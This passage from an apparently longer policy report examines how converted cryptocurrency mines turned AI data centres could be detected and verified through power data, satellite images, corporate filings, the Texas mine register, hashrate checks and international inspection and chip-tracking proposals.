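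Local officials or utilities may have known about some of the mines and left them alone, so the figures don't show that the mines went undetected. An international agreement would face the same problem if officials protected an AI site, and better meters would not solve it.

Hidden mining is also easier to scatter than AI training, because mining machines don't have to be linked. The 2.6 GW could have been spread over thousands of small sites, each using far too little power to stand out. China's experience therefore gives more reason to worry about missing small groups of AI chips than about missing a single 200 MW conversion.

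### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if few sites have been converted. EIA lists 137 mines, which CARNM also uses as a rough pool of sites that might convert. Suppose 10 have become AI data centres and 127 are still mining. If a test of hourly data catches 90% of the conversions but wrongly flags 10% of the working mines, it will flag 9 conversions and about 13 working mines.

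The test would correctly flag 9 sites and wrongly flag 12.7 on average. The share of flags that are right is:

9 ÷ (9 + 12.7) ≈ 41%

The analyst could then apply a second, equally accurate test, perhaps based on images, and keep only the sites that both tests flag. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 86% of the remaining flags are correct.

| Rule | Conversions flagged | Working mines flagged | Flags that are right |
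|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One test | 9.0 | 12.7 | 41% |
| Both tests agree | 8.1 | 1.3 | 86% |
| Either test | 9.9 | 24.1 | 29% |

Requiring both tests to agree misses about two of the ten conversions, instead of the one missed with a single test. An agency able to check 34 sites might prefer to follow up every flag from either test, which would miss almost none.

Combining power data with images will probably work less well for converted mines than some researchers expect. Koopmanschap and Barten regard the two as independent, and Wasil and colleagues likewise expect imperfect methods to make up for each other's weaknesses. But a miner who replaces old machines and their cooling equipment could cause a gap in the power record and visible building work at the same time, misleading both tests. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the working mines that the first had wrongly flagged, only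 56% of the remaining flags would be correct.

The 90% and 10% are also assumptions, and the result depends heavily on how many sites have been converted. Most owners announce their conversions, so those sites can be excluded. If one undeclared data centre remained among the 127 working mines, a flag from one test would be right only about 7% of the time, and a flag from both tests would be right 39% of the time. If the agency examined only the sites flagged by both, it would have about two to check and a 19% chance of missing the data centre.

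## Using company records, registers and inspections to check a site

Images and power data can narrow a long list of mines to a few suspected conversions. Public documents can often show which of these have become AI data centres, because most American conversions leave a lot of paperwork. Private owners leave much less, and even a detailed announcement may omit the tenant's name.

### What listed miners publish

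A company with shares on an American stock exchange generally has to report an important contract within four business days. It also updates investors every quarter, and analysts can ask about particular sites on the earnings call. Draper's account of IREN's retrofits in British Columbia came from one of these calls. Private developers have no such duty, so a listed company's converted mine can be easier to track through company records than a private developer's new data centre.

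Investors often learn about mine closures too. Hut 8 and American Bitcoin are both publicly listed, so outsiders knew in advance that about 200 MW of mining machines had to be removed from one site by January. An analyst who sees that site's power use fall sharply will know why.

Regulators hold other useful records. The state building record for Core Scientific's Denton site gave the cost and planned completion date of the work, and TeraWulf's filings in Kentucky include its power contract. Large sets of backup generators usually need an air permit, and the application normally gives their number and size. Developers often install 1.2 to 2 times as much generation as IT capacity, so if a mine applied for 80 generators of 2.5 MW each (200 MW in total), the planned hall would probably have 100 to 167 MW of IT capacity. An observer could make that estimate before construction starts.

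The lack of a permit proves little, however. A retrofit may not need one if the tenant doesn't want backup power, and in Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines while its permit application was still pending. In countries where permits aren't public, outside observers can't use this method.

### What one announcement reveals

CleanSpark's lease at its mining campus in Sandersville, Georgia, is typical of what a listed miner discloses. CleanSpark (2026) described the lease in its August update to investors. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised CleanSpark, gave the extension options in *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*, and The Block reported the value with extensions in *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026).

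| Question | What the public can learn |
|---|---|
| Where is it? | Sandersville, Georgia |
| How large is it? | 175 MW of IT capacity |
| When will it open? | First delivery expected in the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| How long is the lease? | 20 years, with two possible five-year extensions |
| What is it worth? | $6.6 billion, or up to $11.6 billion with extensions |
| Who is the tenant? | An unnamed global technology company with a high credit rating |

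With an IT load of 175 MW and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the site would need 210 to 245 MW from the grid. At the ratios of computing to power that Epoch AI used for Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPU v7, that IT load would support computing equivalent to about 210,000 to 250,000 H100s. The true figure could be higher, because the tenant may install newer chips by late 2027.

The lease also suggests where the tenant might go next. According to The Block, the tenant has exclusivity over CleanSpark's whole 885 MW Texas portfolio, so an observer could start watching those sites now.

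These details come from the company and its lawyers. The size and length of the lease are probably reliable, since misleading investors about them could bring legal trouble. The delivery date is only a forecast, and Core Scientific's record at Denton shows how far delivery can fall behind such forecasts.

### Tenants without names

Unnamed tenants are common in the largest deals. Hut 8 declined to name its tenant at Beacon Point, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), and it hasn't named the tenant for its December lease. Together with CleanSpark's lease and Riot's at Corsicana, the two Hut 8 leases are worth about $52 billion, roughly a third of the $158 billion or so that AI tenants have promised miners.

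Sometimes the host discloses neither the tenant nor the site. The Energy Mag's *Cipher Digital Lands Third AI Data Center Lease, Secures $200M Credit Facility* (2026) reports that Cipher will build a data centre for an undisclosed tenant at "one of its existing sites". An observer would have to check images of all Cipher's sites to find out which one.

The tenant's credit rating reduces the number of possible companies, since few both have a very high rating and need 175 MW of computing. But even a named tenant may not be the user. CoreWeave is the tenant at Denton, but Epoch AI thinks the user is OpenAI.

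This secrecy matters more to the public than to governments, because the host knows who pays the rent and a government with the right legal powers could require it to disclose the name.

### Owners who publish little

Private owners are harder to track. EIA could not establish the maximum electricity demand of about a quarter of the mines it found, even with company reports.

Foreign ownership also makes sites harder to check. *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming* (Rowe, 2024) reports that the New York Times found mines owned or run by Chinese companies in at least 12 states, together using as much energy as 1.5 million homes. At about 1.2 kW per home, the mines drew an average of 1.8 GW.

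Rowe used land deeds to show that Polaris Technologies, a mining company with a Chinese chief executive, had bought an industrial site in Muskogee, Oklahoma, from the state. She reports that the company was building a $100 million data centre there. Investigators usually need to know which county to search to find such a deed, so deeds are more useful for checking a suspected site than for discovering one.

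### Texas's register of mines

Texas requires cryptocurrency mines in the ERCOT region to register with the state if they need more than 75 MW and can choose to interrupt at least 10% of their peak demand. The rule is in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*, which the commissioners signed in November 2024.

The operator must give the site's address, its landowner or host, a description of the buildings, and the names of the operator's parent companies and principals. It must also report the previous year's peak demand and total consumption, and forecast peak demand for the next five years. It must report any change within 30 days and renew the registration by 1 March each year.

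The register would give observers a good list of sites to check, but it isn't public. MARA and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, asked the commission to protect confidential information. The commission replied that the public would have no access to the online tool, and that most of the information was already available elsewhere. It shares the entries with ERCOT.

In Texas, an operator doesn't have to report explicitly that its mine has become an AI data centre. Satoshi Energy, commenting on the draft, asked for a procedure to remove repurposed sites from the register. The commission refused because the operator could let the registration lapse. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Flexible Load Registration* defines a mine as a facility that uses electronic equipment to add virtual currency transactions to a distributed ledger, so a site that has stopped mining no longer fits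 the definition. While some mining continues, the operator would still have to report related changes, such as a new building or a smaller interruptible share.

ERCOT may not learn that a mine's registration has lapsed until long after the mine has closed. If a mine renewed on 1 March 2026 and closed a month later, its registration would last until 1 March 2027. Commission staff would then have until 31 January 2028 to tell ERCOT that it had lapsed, 22 months after the mine closed. Staff might not know whether the operator had converted the site or gone bankrupt. ERCOT would probably learn of a conversion sooner through its proposed review of new equipment, if that takes effect.

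The register can also make an AI site look like a mine. Satoshi Energy proposed that a site should register only if mining used at least half its power, but the commission rejected this because the law contains no such exception. A campus with 90 MW of AI computing and 10 MW of mining that it can switch off would still have to register as a mine. Mines below the size threshold don't appear in the register. MARA's sites, for example, average 61 MW, which is below it.

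An operator that fails to register can keep running but may have to pay a penalty. MARA and the power company Vistra wanted the lowest class of penalty, capped at $1,000 per violation per day. The commission kept a higher class because it doubted such a small sum would influence companies of this size.

### How MineOne came to notice

In June 2022 MineOne bought 12 acres within a mile of F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Cheyenne, Wyoming, which is home to nuclear missiles. It then equipped the site for cryptocurrency mining. President Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), names four buyers, two registered in Delaware and two in the British Virgin Islands. One of the four, MineOne Partners, was ultimately majority-owned by Chinese nationals.

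The mine was in plain view, but MineOne had not reported its purchase of the site to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for security risks. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024), MineOne filed only after a public tip led CFIUS to investigate.

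The tip came from Microsoft, according to the New York Times report that Rowe cites. The mine was next to a Microsoft data centre that supported the Pentagon. In 2022 the company warned CFIUS about the mine's location, and by October 2023 federal officials said they had been tracking the operation for months (Wolfson, 2023, *Feds Cite National Security Concerns Over Wyo. Bitcoin Miners*).

On 13 May 2024, almost two years after MineOne bought the site, Biden gave the company 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the property. This was the first time a president had blocked a property deal in this way, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base*. That September, Cowboy State Daily's *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024) reported that CleanSpark was taking over the site.

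The case is encouraging because a tip worked, but few mines have a neighbour with as much expertise and as strong a motive as Microsoft. The case also concerned who owned the mine and where it was, so it provides little evidence of how quickly anyone would notice a change from mining to AI. CFIUS could review the purchase because the site was close to the base, and it might not have had the power to review a similar purchase far from any sensitive site.

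Before Biden ordered the sale, CFIUS considered whether an agreement with MineOne could deal with the risk, but concluded that none would be effective, verifiable and possible to monitor. The Treasury says that a company's conduct can affect these judgements, so MineOne's late filing may have counted against it. After the order, officials could enter the site on reasonable notice, copy records, audit computer systems and question staff.

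### Testing a claim that a site still mines

The owner of a suspected site may say that it is still mining bitcoin. An inspector can reliably check part of this claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes mining as the clearest example of computing whose output an inspector can authenticate quickly and with near-certainty, without repeating the work. Machines must compute vast numbers of hashes to find a valid result, but anyone can check that result with a single calculation.

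The inspector can also work out how much bitcoin the site should earn:

site's hashrate = power ÷ energy per hash

expected bitcoin a day = site's hashrate ÷ network hashrate × bitcoin paid a day

The Bitcoin network creates about 450 new bitcoin a day, 3.125 for each of roughly 144 blocks. A mine whose machines draw 100 MW and use 20 joules per terahash (a trillion hashes) produces 5 exahashes a second. On a network of 1,000 exahashes a second, it should earn 5 ÷ 1,000 × 450, or 2.25 bitcoin a day, plus a little in transaction fees.

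The network was smaller than that in 2026. CoinShares put 35 exahashes a second at about 4.7% of the network, which implies a total of about 745. Newer machines also use less energy per hash. ForkLog reports that CleanSpark expected 45 MW in Cheyenne to add 3 exahashes a second, or 15 joules per terahash.

| | Round figures | 2026 network | 2026 network, newer machines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power used by the machines | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
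| Energy per terahash | 20 J | 20 J | 15 J |
| Site's hashrate | 5 EH/s | 5 EH/s | 6.7 EH/s |
| Network hashrate | 1,000 EH/s | 745 EH/s | 745 EH/s |
| Expected bitcoin a day | 2.25 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Earnings also depend on luck. Mining alone, the mine in the middle column would find about 29 blocks in 30 days, with a typical variation of about five, so its income in a given month could easily be a fifth above or below average.

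Counting results that meet a lower standard than the bitcoin network requires gives a more precise estimate of hashrate. Mining pools already do this to decide how much to pay each member. Each machine submits every such result, and the pool estimates the machine's hashrate from the count. With 10,000 results, the typical random error is 1%. The inspector can also give the machines a fresh number to include in their calculations, which shows that the results are new.

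Hashing results sent over the internet prove that machines did the work, but not where those machines are, because the results look the same from anywhere. An inspector can compare the mine's reported hashrate with readings from the site's electricity meter. If the mine cuts its power by half for an hour, its hashrate should also drop by about half. A mine that cuts its power when electricity prices rise will provide many such tests in a normal summer. A site visit would settle the question more directly.

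The test can also miss other computing on the site. Suppose the inspector confirms 5 exahashes a second at a site whose computers draw 100 MW, but doesn't know which mining machines it has. If the machines use 20 joules per terahash, they would draw all 100 MW. If they use 15, they would draw 75 MW and leave 25 MW unexplained, enough for about 20,000 H100s. Recording the models of the machines during a visit would remove most of this uncertainty.

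### What an international agreement could add

Proposals for international AI agreements usually start with each government declaring its AI data centres and chips, which inspectors then check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at each data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. If the owner of a former cryptocurrency mine has declared it, inspectors could check it much like any other data centre.

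Finding an undeclared data centre is harder. Inspectors could visit sites that look suspicious in images or power data, and a short visit should be enough to tell mining machines from AI servers. They could also visit mines at random. If they checked 20 of the 137 American mines on EIA's list each year, they would have about a 15% chance of finding an undeclared data centre at one of the 137 in the first year. Visiting them all would take seven years at that rate, but a well-funded inspectorate could do it much sooner.

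*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. IAEA inspectors check a building's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Inspectors could do the same when a site is rebuilt, but not when it is retrofitted, because the building already stands and the plans of an old mine or factory may be out of date.

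Tracking AI chips from the factory avoids this problem. If inspectors know where every chip went, it doesn't matter whether the building used to be a smelter or a field. Chips could also help prove their location by replying to servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is no more than 100 km away. An operator could delay the reply but couldn't make the signal travel faster. The method would not distinguish a declared data centre from a former mine 20 km away, so inspectors would still need to count the chips at the declared site.

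Scher and Thiergart warn that these location checks depend on a secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could fake that chip's location. The method also needs new chips, or an extra processor beside existing ones.

Whistleblowers can report a conversion without any of this technology. A large conversion involves electricians, network engineers and equipment suppliers as well as the AI developer's own staff. How well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many of these people know what the site is for and how loyal they are to the owner.

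| Measure | Does it depend on the site's history? | Main weakness at a former mine |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | No | The owner may not declare the site |
| Inspection of suspect sites | Yes, because inspectors need a reason to choose it | A retrofit may give little reason for suspicion |
| Random visits to mines | Yes, because inspectors need a list of mines | Private mines may be missing from the list |
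| Building design checks | Yes | A retrofit involves little construction to inspect |
| Chip tracking | No | Inspectors may lose track of chips sold before it began |
| Whistleblower programmes | No | Few workers may know what the site is for |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that disguising a data centre as another kind of facility would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than building one openly. This seems less true of a retrofitted old mine, which already has a building and a power connection. Chip tracking and whistleblower programmes are therefore the most useful additions for these sites, because they can work even if nobody has noticed the building.

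### Cost, secrecy and sovereignty

The main expense in visiting mines and counting chips is trained staff. Secure chips would cost far more if governments had to replace those already in use. IREN's chips and related equipment for one Microsoft contract cost $5.8 billion. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the more technical methods to need years of research before they can be used.

AI companies will also worry about secrecy. Some won't let a host publish their name, so they are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that badly designed checks could leak models or give too much power to whoever runs them. One proposed safeguard is to follow the IAEA's practice of keeping measuring devices on site and having inspectors read the logs there under the owner's supervision. Counting chips also reveals much less than examining the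 models running on them.

The objection that inspections would expose secrets is weakest at a site that really is a mine. Mining machines are standard products and the calculation they perform is public, so the owner has little to lose from an inspection. A government that refused access to such a site would increase suspicion, and an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation.

Sovereignty may be the hardest objection to overcome. In the MineOne case, American officials used American law at a site beside a missile base in Wyoming. Under an agreement with China, the United States might have to admit Chinese inspectors to a mine beside that base, just after expelling a Chinese-owned company from the mine. Inspectors from a neutral country would be easier to accept, but they would probably take longer to organise and would lack the support of a major power's intelligence services.
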